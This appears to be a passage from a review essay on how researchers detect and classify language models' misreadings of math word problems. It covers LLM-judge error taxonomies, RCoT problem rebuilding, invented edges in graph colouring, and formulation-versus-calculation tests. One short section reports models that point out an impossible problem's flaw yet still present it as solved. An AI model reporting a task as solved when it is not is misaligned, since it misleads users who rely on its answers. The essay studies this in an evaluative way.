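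### Letting the categories come from the errors

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, argue that fixed lists fail because their categories are broad and ambiguous. They had 15 models answer every problem ten times in four benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH, AQuA and SVAMP (a set of simple elementary problems). After removing answers that differed from the key only in format, they had 304,865 wrong solutions, from which they derived categories in three steps.

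1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives the problem, the correct answer and the wrong solution. It explains the errors, then sums up the causes in fewer than four short phrases that leave out the details of the problem.
2. A second model turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k groups, and each group becomes a category.

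K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their groups,

Σᵢ Σ_{x ∈ Cᵢ} ‖x − μᵢ‖²,

where Cᵢ is the i-th group and μᵢ is its centre. The minimum falls as k rises, so it cannot by itself show how many categories to use. Sun and colleagues chose 39 with the help of measures that also consider how well separated the groups are. Other clustering algorithms produced 26, 28 and 38 groups from the same data, so there is nothing natural about the number 39.

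Five of the categories clearly concern understanding:

- misunderstanding the problem's requirements
- considering its constraints insufficiently
- making wrong assumptions after misinterpreting conditions
- misinterpreting what the problem asks for
- setting up the wrong equation after misinterpreting conditions

The first and fourth categories sound almost identical. The method groups errors by how GPT-4o phrases them, so the same kind of misreading can end up in different categories. The second category probably contains many dropped conditions, but no category exactly matches any of the four types used here.

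Together, the five categories make up 31 percent of the labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28 percent for GPT-4o and 21 percent for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Across all 15 models, the share ranges from 21 to 37 percent. These percentages can't safely be converted into shares of wrong solutions, because the published counts add up to about 4.6 labels per solution, more than the prompt allowed.

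The hand counts showed no such fall in better models, and the fall here may come partly from the mix of benchmarks. A strong model gets most of the easy problems right, so a larger share of its errors comes from MATH, where misreadings tend to make up less of the total. Consistent with this, failures to analyse boundary cases rose from 1 percent of labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 7 percent for o1-mini. GPT-4o misread requirements on all four benchmarks, but many of its errors on SVAMP came from ambiguous problems.

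To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o label solutions using Li and colleagues' nine fixed types. It was right 36 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent under the new framework. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 27 and 75 percent. The comparison may have been unfair to the fixed list, because a worked example in its prompt labels a multiplication error as a hallucination. In that example, a problem about a vacuum cleaner seller named Melanie, the solution sets up the right equation but multiplies it out incorrectly.

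The new framework's prompt has similar faults. One of its three examples pairs a problem about fruit drinks with a solution about comic books and a rowing boat. Another calls a sign error in algebra a "misinterpretation" of how to combine terms, which could lead the judge to describe ordinary algebra errors as misunderstandings.

People also reviewed GPT-4o's explanations of the errors and judged 95 to 99 percent of them correct on GSM8K and 85 to 94 percent on MATH, depending on which model had made the errors. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can usually explain an error when it has the correct answer. It is weaker evidence for the share of errors in each category, because a reviewer who accepts an explanation may not have chosen the same label independently, and an error can be explained correctly but still put in the wrong cluster.

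### Asking models about their own mistakes

Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs understand Math?*, based their error categories on models' accounts of their own errors. They gave MATH problems to four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B. When a model answered wrongly, they showed it the correct solution and asked where its reasoning had diverged. They clustered these reflections into seven categories. Two concern understanding: *complete misunderstanding*, where the model entirely fails to understand the question and its requirements, and *partial misunderstanding*, where it fails to understand some part of them. The other five are an unrelated method, a suitable method applied incorrectly, a calculation error, incoherent text and no final answer.

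The two misunderstanding labels differ in degree, whereas Sun and colleagues' categories are meant to identify what the model misunderstood. Degree is useful for grading, and Singha Roy and colleagues use the labels to calculate an overall score for how faulty a solution is. But a partial misunderstanding could mean that the model dropped, invented or misread a condition, and these errors might need different fixes.

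A model's reflections are also doubtful evidence about its own mistakes, because once it has the correct solution, it can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the error arose. The researchers used a different model, Mathstral 7B, for the final labelling. When they compared its labels with human ones on 105 solutions, most matched. The researchers do not report how often each label occurred, so their work gives no estimate of how common misreading is.

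### Flagging misreading separately from bad logic

In the studies above, the judge classifies or explains the errors in a wrong solution. A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question about each kind of failure, in correct solutions as well as wrong ones. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o this way in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. Their label "context_misread" applies when a solution answers the wrong question, misreads values or misinterprets constraints. "Logical_failure" applies when it contains invalid inferences, contradictions or steps that do not follow. A solution can receive both labels.

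The text-only part of the study covers 8,282 solutions from eight small models (4 to 9 billion parameters). Four are thinking models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The benchmarks are LogiQA2 (logic puzzles), MATH-500 (a selection from MATH) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 academic fields).

| Benchmark | Models | Misread | Logical failure | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
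| LogiQA2 | thinking | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| LogiQA2 | other | 40% | 44% | 42% |
| MATH-500 | thinking | 20% | 29% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | other | 23% | 29% | 26% |
| MMLU-Pro | thinking | 42% | 51% | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | other | 41% | 41% | 49% |

Only 10 percent of solutions flagged for misreading were correct, compared with 87 percent of the rest, a larger gap than for any other failure label. But GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it assigned the labels, so it may have flagged some solutions partly because their answers were wrong. If so, the labeling itself contributed to the gap. To find out whether the flag predicts errors, researchers would need to hide the correct answer from the model that assigns the labels.

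The judge's rates seem suspiciously high. On MATH-500, it flagged about as many solutions as were wrong, but when Yoshida and colleagues counted errors by hand on MATH, errors of understanding made up at most 32 percent of wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o flagged 66 percent of one small model's solutions as misreading the question, although only 51 percent had wrong answers. These questions are difficult mainly because of the science, so it seems unlikely that the model misread two thirds of them.

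Across the three benchmarks, the totals imply that about 77 percent of wrong solutions had the misreading flag and 83 percent had the logical-failure flag. So at most 17 percent could have been pure misreadings, with no logical failure. If the labels are right, most solutions with a misreading also contained a logical failure. But the judge may have counted a sound step from a misread condition as a logical failure, because it does not follow from the original problem.

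To check the labels, Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other judges on 600 solutions. Cohen's kappa, averaged over all the labels, was between 0.46 and 0.56, which is moderate agreement. A manual check of 120 solutions agreed with GPT-4o 95 percent of the time, but it covered only six labels central to the paper's argument. The paper gives no separate agreement figure for the misreading flag.

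### How well recent judges agree with people

Other recent studies suggest that judges are better at deciding whether an answer is correct than at identifying the kind of error it contains. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which used riddles from many cultures, judges agreed with people on correctness with a kappa of about 0.8, but on detailed types of response with a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.52. People agreed with one another on these types at only 0.31 to 0.41, so a low score for a judge may partly reflect unclear categories.

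Human graders can agree closely on marks in mathematics if the marking scheme is clear. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses solutions written by people, two graders gave exactly the same mark 82 percent of the time and never disagreed severely. Judge models deviated much more, often because they gave undeserved partial credit or overlooked logical gaps.

Language models seem to judge solutions more accurately when asked narrower questions. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single judge asked to assess a whole solution agreed poorly with human labels on 80 examples. The researchers then used one judge for the final answer and four more for separate kinds of faulty step. Together these reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A judge that only checks whether a solution uses every stated condition might likewise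 do better than one choosing among nine labels, but none of these three studies measures that task.

### When the judge misreads the same sentence

Using a language model to detect misreadings is partly circular, because the judge has to read the problem too. Suppose a model reads "by 5 hours" as "to 5 hours" in the air conditioner problem and answers 81 kilowatt-hours instead of 135. A judge that makes the same mistake and has no answer key will find nothing wrong. If it has only the correct answer, 135, it will detect an error but may look for it in the arithmetic, because the reading seems correct. A full reference solution, 5 × 0.9 × 30, gives it a better chance of finding the misreading.

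The answer key can also lead a model judge, like a human labeller, to reject a reasonable reading of the problem. In *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges rejected 25 to 29 percent of the valid answers that differed from the expected one, but only about 5 percent of the answers that people had simply marked correct.

Adding more judges may not fix either issue, because models trained on similar text may misread the same sentences. A simple precaution is to have the judge solve the problem first, without the answer key. If it gives the same wrong answer as the model it is judging, there is little reason to trust its label for that solution. Finding out how often the remaining labels are wrong requires comparing them with labels made by people.

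### What a machine-labelled count should report

Overall accuracy is not enough to correct a count. Let s be the true share of wrong answers that involve a misreading and p the share that the judge reports. If the judge detects a proportion h of the real misreadings and wrongly applies the label to a proportion f of the other errors, then

p = s × h + (1 − s) × f, so s = (p − f) / (h − f).

Suppose a judge labels 34 percent of errors as misreadings and detects 70 percent of real misreadings. If it also wrongly labels 10 percent of other errors as misreadings, the true share is 40 percent. If it wrongly labels 30 percent of them, the true share is only 10 percent. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Nyandwi and colleagues report these detection and false-alarm rates for misreadings, so readers cannot correct their figures this way.

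Before readers believe a machine-labelled share of misreadings, the report should state at least:

- which model was the judge, its full prompt, and whether it had the final answer or a reference solution
- what counts as a misreading, including where invented conditions and misread questions go
- whether a solution can have several labels, and whether the percentages are of labels, wrong answers or all questions
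- h and f for the misreading label, measured on a random sample from the same data that at least two people labelled without seeing the judge's labels
- how often those people agreed with each other
- how many solutions the sample contained

A sample of a few hundred wrong solutions can be enough to estimate h. If people find 100 misreadings and the judge detects 80 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for h runs from about 71 to 87 percent. If misreadings make up 30 percent of errors, people would have to label about 330 wrong solutions by hand to find 100 of them.

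## Checking whether the answer fits the problem the model solved

An error is a pure misreading only if the answer is correct for the misread problem, and a labeller who marks it "misunderstood the question" may not have checked this. Two methods come closer to establishing it. RCoT (Xue and colleagues) writes out the problem that a solution appears to solve and compares it with the original. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) studies puzzles in which models invent conditions, and checks whether the wrong answers would have been right if those conditions had been real.

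### Rebuilding the problem from the solution

RCoT is short for "reversing chain-of-thought". One model, ChatGPT in most of the experiments, carries out every step.

1. It receives the solution without the original problem, and writes the problem that the solution answers.
2. It splits the original problem and the rebuilt one into two lists of conditions.
3. It takes each original condition and decides whether it follows from the rebuilt list. If not, the solution has overlooked or replaced that condition.
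4. It takes each rebuilt condition and decides whether it follows from the original list. If not, the solution has invented that condition.
5. It decides whether the two problems ask the same thing.
6. If it has found any difference, it receives a message listing the differences and revises the solution. Otherwise the original answer stands.

In the notation used earlier, step 3 checks whether C′ implies every condition in C, and step 4 checks whether C implies every condition in C′. If both hold, the two sets are equivalent, even if they are worded differently. The two checks also help to separate the types of misreading, because a dropped condition fails only step 3, an added condition fails only step 4, and a replaced condition fails both.

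In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT replaced a condition in the problem. The task was to find how many stacks of 8 Lana can make from 72 nickels. ChatGPT divided 72 by 5, perhaps because a nickel is worth 5 cents, and rounded 14.4 down to 14. From this solution it rebuilt a problem in which Lana makes piles of 5. Neither "stacks of 8" nor "piles of 5" follows from the other problem's conditions, so RCoT reported the first as overlooked and the second as invented. ChatGPT then corrected its answer to 9.

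A model that rebuilds a problem from its solution can also recover the question from the calculation. ChatGPT's solution to the junk mail problem ended by giving 3,888 as the number of pieces for each block, but the problem it rebuilt from that solution was to find the total.

### Why comparing whole texts fails

Steps 2 to 5 may look like an elaborate way to compare two short paragraphs. Another of the paper's examples shows why they help. Rebecca wants to split a collection of eggs into groups of 3. She has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles. How many groups will there be? Only the eggs matter, so the answer is 9 / 3 = 3. In ChatGPT's rebuilt problem, the groups can contain any of the items, which gives

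(9 + 99 + 27) / 3 = 45.

Xue and colleagues first had ChatGPT compare the two full texts. It found no difference, and explained that the question in both problems is how many groups of 3 items one can make from the eggs, bananas and marbles. This misdescribes the original, so the comparison repeated the misreading it was meant to catch. The mistake is easy to make because the two texts share all their numbers and objects, have almost the same question, and differ only in which objects are grouped.

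ChatGPT then checked whether one condition, "group items into sets of 3", followed from the original list. It answered no, because Rebecca only wants to split the eggs.

The comparison method had a large effect on GSM8K scores. ChatGPT scored 79.0 percent without revision and 82.0 percent with RCoT, but 74.2 percent when it compared whole texts. An answer that passes the comparison is kept, so missing real faults could not have lowered the score below 79.0. When comparing whole texts, ChatGPT must also have reported faults in correct solutions and then changed their answers to wrong ones.

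### What RCoT detected and repaired

Xue and colleagues also ran RCoT on the 100 wrong answers they had sorted by hand. It found the cause of 5 of the 6 overlooked conditions, 5 of the 8 misinterpreted questions and 16 of the 31 hallucinated conditions, for a total of 26 of the 45 misreadings. It explained none of the other 55 errors. This is expected, because RCoT can still reconstruct the original problem exactly from a solution that contains a multiplication error.

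These samples are too small to rank the types with confidence. For overlooked conditions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 percent, which includes the 52 percent found for hallucinated conditions. All 100 answers were wrong, so the test doesn't show how often RCoT finds a fault in a correct solution.

If the mix of errors on GSM8K was similar, misreadings account for about 9 of the 21 points ChatGPT lost there, and RCoT would have detected the misreadings behind about 5.5 of those points. The score rose by only 3 points, so either many revisions failed even though RCoT had found the fault, or new errors in previously correct answers cancelled some of the gains.

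The researchers then replaced RCoT's feedback with their own, and also tried telling ChatGPT only that its answer was wrong. The table gives the resulting GSM8K scores. Without feedback, ChatGPT scored 79.0 percent.

| Source of the feedback | "Wrong" only | Fault explained |
|---|---|---|
| RCoT | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| People | 86.3% | 94.6% |

Explaining the fault added 8.3 points when people did it and 2.0 when RCoT did. But people were well ahead of RCoT even without explanations, presumably because they could tell which answers were wrong, and retrying only those answers can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

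The 94.6 percent is also an imperfect measure of the possible benefit of better reading, because some of the human feedback nearly gave away the method. In one problem, a series has 11 books and 17 movies, and "you" have read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the movies. The problem asks how many more movies you have watched than books you have read, and the expected answer is 21 − 7 = 14. The human feedback told ChatGPT that it only needed the numbers read and watched, which left little to do but subtract.

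All these scores are outdated, because newer models such as o3 make so few mistakes on GSM8K that such a method has few left to correct.

### How invented conditions escape

Xue and colleagues do not explain why RCoT missed almost half of the hallucinated conditions, but their examples suggest that these conditions can be lost when the model rebuilds the problem. In the problem about the series, nobody can watch 21 of 17 movies, so ChatGPT treated some of the 21 as repeats, counted 17 different movies, and answered 17 − 7 = 10. The problem it rebuilt describes a person who owns 11 books and 21 movies and has finished 7 books and 17 movies, but it leaves out the invented condition that some movies were repeats.

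RCoT reported the wrong fault, flagging the claim that the person *has* 11 books and 21 movies. ChatGPT's revised solution contained the same assumption about repeats and gave the same answer.

Some invented conditions would be hard to fit into a sensible problem. In one problem, Martha collects one shell a month from her fifth birthday to her tenth, for a total of 60. ChatGPT calculated 60, then added 12 more without explanation. A model asked to write a natural problem from this solution could easily leave out the extra 12 shells, and the rebuilt problem would then match the original.

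The rebuilt problem can also be plainly wrong. In one problem, Danny finds 71 bottle caps and 24 wrappers at the park, and now has 28 caps and 16 wrappers in his collection. How many more caps than wrappers does he have now? The answer is 28 − 16 = 12. ChatGPT added what he found to what he has now and answered 99 − 40 = 59. In its rebuilt problem, Danny finds 28 caps and 16 wrappers and now has 71 and 24. The answer to that problem is 71 − 24 = 47, not 59, so it cannot be the problem ChatGPT solved. The answer 59 would be correct if Danny had the 28 caps and 16 wrappers before he went to the park.

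RCoT could catch such cases by solving the rebuilt problem and comparing the result with the original wrong answer, a step Xue and colleagues did not include. This would also complete the test for a pure misreading. The nickel solution passes, since 72 nickels make 14 full piles of 5. Danny's fails, so either the rebuilt problem is wrong or the solution contains another error.

### Rebuilding with newer models

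Researchers who translate English into formal logic use a similar round trip and have studied its weaknesses more closely. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A program checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. A mismatch could come from an error in any of the three translations, and two equivalent versions could still share the same error.

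The main difficulty was finding the faulty step. GPT-5.2 did this unreliably, and repairs based on its diagnoses lost their advantage over simpler methods. The advantage returned when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it for the diagnosis only. RCoT has no diagnosis step, so it attributes every difference between the original and rebuilt problems to an error in the solution, even when the error came from rebuilding the problem.

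*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blind rebuilding works better than direct comparison, using 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, some of which did not match. In blind rebuilding, one model described the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and another compared that description with the requirement. The score was the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs rejected. Blind rebuilding scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than a single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement and had the same guidance on what to look for.

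The share of mismatches detected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points when the first model could see the requirement. This is a concern for RCoT because a chain of thought often repeats phrases from the problem, and the model rebuilding the problem can copy them.

The advantage of blind rebuilding may not last as models improve. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did about as well without rebuilding. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the round trip did worse than direct comparison. None of these results shows how well blind rebuilding would now work on solutions to word problems, because a formal statement has a precise meaning, while a chain of thought may be vague or contradict itself.

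### Invented edges in graph colouring

Graph colouring avoids the uncertainty of rebuilding because its conditions are simple enough for a program to check. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some pairs of vertices. The task is to give each vertex one of k colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends, or to say that this is impossible.

Heyman and Zylberberg also presented the task as a story about a party. Each guest wears a shirt in one of k colours, and nobody wants to match a friend. One of their prompts has eight guests, four colours and a list of 21 friendships. Bob, Carol and Dave are all friends with one another, and Fran and Heather are each friends with all three, but not with each other. A valid plan exists:

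- yellow for Fran and Heather
- red for Bob and George
- blue for Dave
- green for Alice, Carol and Ethan

Now suppose a model adds a friendship between Fran and Heather. Bob, Carol, Dave, Fran and Heather would then need five different colours, but there are only four. The answer "impossible" would be wrong for the stated problem but correct for the one with the extra friendship, so the error would be a pure misreading with one invented condition.

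The study tested six reasoning models from 2024 and 2025: o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a beta version of Grok 3 Mini. The main set had 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours, of which 306 had a valid colouring. Each model received every graph five times with numbered vertices and five times described as a party.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on over 10 percent of the colourable problems with numbered vertices and over 20 percent of those about the party. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts with numbered vertices and two errors in 2,500 with the party. On simpler problems with four vertices and two colours, no model was wrong more than about 2 percent of the time.

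The two framings contain the same conditions, so any difference in performance between them has to come from the wording. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also did worse on the party version, but Grok 3 Mini at low effort did better on it, so a story is not always harder than the bare mathematics.

For nearly every model, most errors were claims that a colourable graph was impossible to colour. Invented edges would produce this pattern because each one adds a restriction. Forgotten edges would instead lead to colourings that break a rule, and those were less common. But a model could also answer "impossible" because it stopped searching too early, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the models invented edges.

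### Would the answer be right if the edges were real?

Heyman and Zylberberg therefore searched the models' written reasoning for edges that were not in the prompt. They used programs to find claims about edges and checked by hand the ones that looked false, so their counts probably miss some false claims. When a model wrongly answered "impossible" and its reasoning contained invented edges, they added those edges to the graph and checked whether a colouring still existed. This check is an exact calculation and needs no judge model.

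The table gives the highest and lowest shares reported for the eight-vertex set, and one result from a set of 500 graphs with 12 vertices and six colours.

| Model | Set and framing | Wrong "impossible" answers | Correct if the edges were real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 vertices, party | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 vertices, numbers | 39 | 33 | 85% |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | 8 vertices, numbers | 143 | 17 | 12% |
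| Grok 3 Mini, high effort | 12 vertices, numbers | 24 | 9 | 38% |

Invented edges could therefore explain nearly all of some models' wrong "impossible" answers, but only a small part of others'. Many solutions contained an invented edge and still reached the right answer, because the correct answer was "impossible" anyway, the extra edge did no harm, or the model corrected itself.

An answer can pass this test by chance. In the party example, seven pairs of guests are not friends. Making either Fran and Heather or Carol and Ethan friends would make the problem impossible, so a friendship invented at random would pass two times in seven. The shares for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 are far above that, but the chance rate depends on the graph, and the paper does not give one for the whole set.

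### Whether the edges cause the errors

A model could reach the answer "impossible" for some other reason and then invent an edge to justify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini do not reveal their chains of thought, so the researchers had only the explanations given with those models' answers.

The researchers tested this without relying on the written reasoning. Models invented some edges more often than others. With vertices numbered 0 to 7, the most common false edge was generally the one between 6 and 7, followed by the one between 5 and 6. In the party problem, it was the friendship between George and Heather, the last two guests on the list. The graphs themselves had no such bias. On the 12-vertex set, the most common false edge was again between the last two vertices.

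They used this habit to build two more sets of colourable eight-vertex graphs. The first contained graphs with many edges, where an extra edge is more likely to make colouring impossible. The second had the same numbers of edges, but every graph lacked the edge between 6 and 7 and would become impossible to colour if that edge were added. If models act on the edges they invent, they should make more errors on the first new set than on the original one, and still more on the second.

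This happened for almost all models and both framings. The comparison uses only final answers, so a misleading chain of thought cannot explain the result. The result is good evidence that invented edges cause some of the errors.

It does not rule out every other explanation. If adding an edge between 6 and 7 makes colouring impossible, then 6 and 7 must have the same colour in every valid colouring. Graphs with this property may also be more tightly constrained in other ways, and therefore harder. A cleaner test would keep the same graphs but renumber their vertices so that 6 and 7 become 0 and 1. If the errors then became less common, the difficulty of the graphs could not explain the drop.

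When the later study fixed the number of edges at 19 or 20, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on graphs that were harder to colour without backtracking. This counts against the idea that the graphs were simply harder to colour. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), Heyman and Zylberberg had blamed reasoning models' errors on a weak search for solutions, because error rates were higher on graphs that are hard to colour without backtracking. But those graphs also tended to have more edges.

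The experiments do not show why models invent edges. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models fail to distinguish facts in the prompt from claims in their own reasoning, and that models confuse high-numbered vertices more easily. They tested neither idea. They did not search for forgotten edges, because an omission is harder to detect in the text. The study therefore measures invented conditions but not dropped ones.

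Invented edges can also make a model reject a correct answer. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 colour graphs and criticise its own attempts. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 graphs, but in 39 of those cases it rejected the colouring by claiming that two vertices of the same colour shared an edge when they did not. A judge model with this weakness would report misreadings in correct solutions.

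### Answers to a problem the model changed openly

An answer can fit a different problem even when the model has not misread anything. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) made 30 mechanics problems impossible by changing one given value or assumption in each, then gave them to 14 models. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull. The other data imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward.

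Three recent models from Anthropic (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw but still reported the problem as solved. In 11 of them, the numbers fitted a corrected problem, most often the beam problem without the gauge reading. A researcher who checked only the numbers would mistake this for a dropped condition.

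A final answer that fits one version of the problem well can show which version the model solved, but only the rest of the reply can show whether the model overlooked the condition or deliberately set it aside.

### Tracing each element back to the prompt

Another approach skips the rebuilding and checks the reasoning against the prompt piece by piece. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) does this for class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a software system, their attributes and their relationships. Under its evidence rule, explicit words in the prompt must justify every element finally chosen in the reasoning.

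One prompt describes a movie shop where an unavailable movie "is ordered". DeepSeek-R1's reasoning added a supplier and a restocking order, which both break the rule because neither appears in the prompt. Rahmanian and colleagues use separate labels for unsupported objects, unsupported relations and details that are too specific, such as a date of birth when the prompt only mentions "patient information".

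The rule starts from the reasoning, so annotators cannot use it to find requirements that the reasoning leaves out. A fourth label covers these missed requirements, which annotators find by starting from the prompt and checking the reasoning against it. For example, a prompt says that tables consist of rows and columns, but the reasoning never includes columns.

Two people who independently annotated 40 chains of thought agreed fairly well on these four kinds of error, with an F1 score of 0.80. DeepSeek-R1 made about 2.2 of these errors per chain of thought, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about 3. The second figure comes from only 20 chains, so it is weak evidence that the newer model makes more of them.

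The rates would probably not apply to word problems, where the rule is too strict. Ordering a movie arguably implies a supplier, and a solution to the problem about Tracy's wire has to use the unstated number of inches in a foot. An exception for common knowledge would fix this, but annotators would have to agree on what counts.

Quoting the prompt is not enough to satisfy the rule either. DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a phrase from the prompt and then drew a conclusion the phrase did not support. In one case it quoted a sentence about how a project creates and uses its work products, and concluded that these products could not exist without the project.

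In the problem about Rebecca's eggs, a check on the numbers alone would find nothing wrong with (9 + 99 + 27) / 3, because every number appears in the prompt. But the prompt doesn't support the assumption that Rebecca is grouping the bananas and marbles as well as the eggs.

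## Testing formulation separately from calculation

Researchers can also test understanding separately from calculation by asking the model only for the formulation, meaning the equations or formal conditions that the prose describes. They grade it and compare the result with the model's score on whole problems. Some also give the model ready-made equations to solve. A model that writes the right equations but gives the wrong answer probably calculated badly. Formulation is the more likely weakness if the model can solve the equations but not the prose problem.

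In one GSM8K problem, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. The formulation is 12 × (50/60), and calculating it gives $10. Suppose a model formulates 80 percent of such problems correctly and can calculate 40 percent of the resulting expressions. If the two abilities are independent, it will solve 32 percent of the problems. Perfect calculation would raise that to 80 percent and perfect formulation to 40 percent, so calculation limits this model more than formulation does.

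Two studies seem to disagree about whether formulation or calculation limits models. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* that the limit was overwhelmingly calculation. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as stories in *From Abstract to Contextual* and attributed about 80 percent of the new failures to formulation.

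These tests do not separate misreading from another cause of wrong formulations. A solver may understand every sentence in a problem and still not know how to turn the problem into an equation, a difficulty that Newman's interviewers called transformation.

### Grade-school problems without a chain of thought

Cheng and colleagues tested seven Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on GSM8K and SVAMP. They turned each problem into four tasks.

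| Task | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
| Calculation | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Formulation with numbers | same as the whole problem | 12 × (50/60) |
| Formulation with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) |

In the main test, the models had to answer without a chain of thought. On GSM8K they made fewer errors on both formulation tasks than on calculation. Llama-3 8B gave the right expression, with letters in place of numbers, for 45.7 percent of problems, and Qwen2.5 32B did so for 76.8 percent.

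The researchers then allowed a chain of thought. The table shows how many percentage points each score rose.

| Task | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Formulation with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Formulation with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

These gains also set upper limits on the models' earlier calculation scores. Llama-3 8B gained 64.8 points, so it cannot have started above 35.2 percent, which means it was worse at calculating than at formulating with letters. Qwen2.5 32B likewise scored at most 41.8 percent on calculation, far below its 76.8 percent on formulation. Working out a long expression in one go is hard for a language model, and writing down intermediate results removes most of that difficulty.

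Even so, Llama-3 8B failed to write the right expression for more than half the problems. Part of that failure may come from the task itself, because a normal solution can proceed in small steps (12 / 60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10) without a single expression for the whole problem. With a chain of thought, the model solved at least 64.8 percent of whole problems but wrote the right expression with letters for only 56.7 percent, so it must have solved some problems for which it could not write the expression.

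Grading adds some error too. A program checked the numerical expressions, but GPT-4o-mini graded those with variables. It agreed with people on 94 percent of 120 samples. In one case it wrongly accepted 12y in place of 12y/x.

The result also depends on the number of steps. SVAMP problems need only one operation, and even the smallest Llama models often did better at calculation than at formulation on them. Choosing the right two numbers from a text that contains others can be harder than subtracting 3 from 5.

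### Looking for the formulation inside the model

A model that can write an expression when asked might not form one when asked only for a number. Cheng and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one problem into the model while it processes another. If the answer changes predictably, the copied state carried the relevant information.

The researchers used short problems with one or two operations and numbers no larger than 50. For example, one problem might call for 5 + 3 and another for 11 − 7. They ran the model on both, then copied the state at one layer from the addition problem into the subtraction problem. In Llama-3 8B, copying layer 13 or 14 made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, because the state transferred the operation but not the numbers. Copying from layer 15 onwards increasingly favoured 8, the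 answer to the addition problem, because by then the state also carried the numbers 5 and 3. The calculation seemed to happen from about layer 18.

The operation also transferred from problems with letters to problems with numbers. When the researchers copied the state for x − y into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model shifted towards answering 2. This happened even when the two problems had different stories and wording. Two Qwen2.5 models showed the same sequence, but at later layers.

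This is good evidence that the models choose an operation before they calculate, even when they write no steps. A wrong number can therefore follow a correct formulation. But the experiment used much easier problems than GSM8K, and Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5 percent of the two-operation problems, too few for the researchers to analyse. The evidence covers only simple cases, and the experiment doesn't measure how often formulation or calculation fails in longer problems.

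### When the model can write down its calculations

Once a similar model can write out each step, calculation is no longer its main obstacle. In *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chung and Toshniwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K questions with a series of equations and no prose. The model gave the right final number for 67.85 percent of problems. When a program calculated the answers from the same equations, 67.63 percent were right. Correcting the arithmetic did not raise the score, so the remaining errors came from wrong equations.

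The model scored 66.41 percent when its equations used descriptive names such as "hourly_rate", but 52.46 percent when they used meaningless labels such as v0 and v1. This supports the suspicion that tests with letters understate how well models formulate ordinary problems. Removing the prose also lowered the score, since the same model scored 76.95 percent after training on normal solutions. LaMDA had also done worse when it wrote only an equation.

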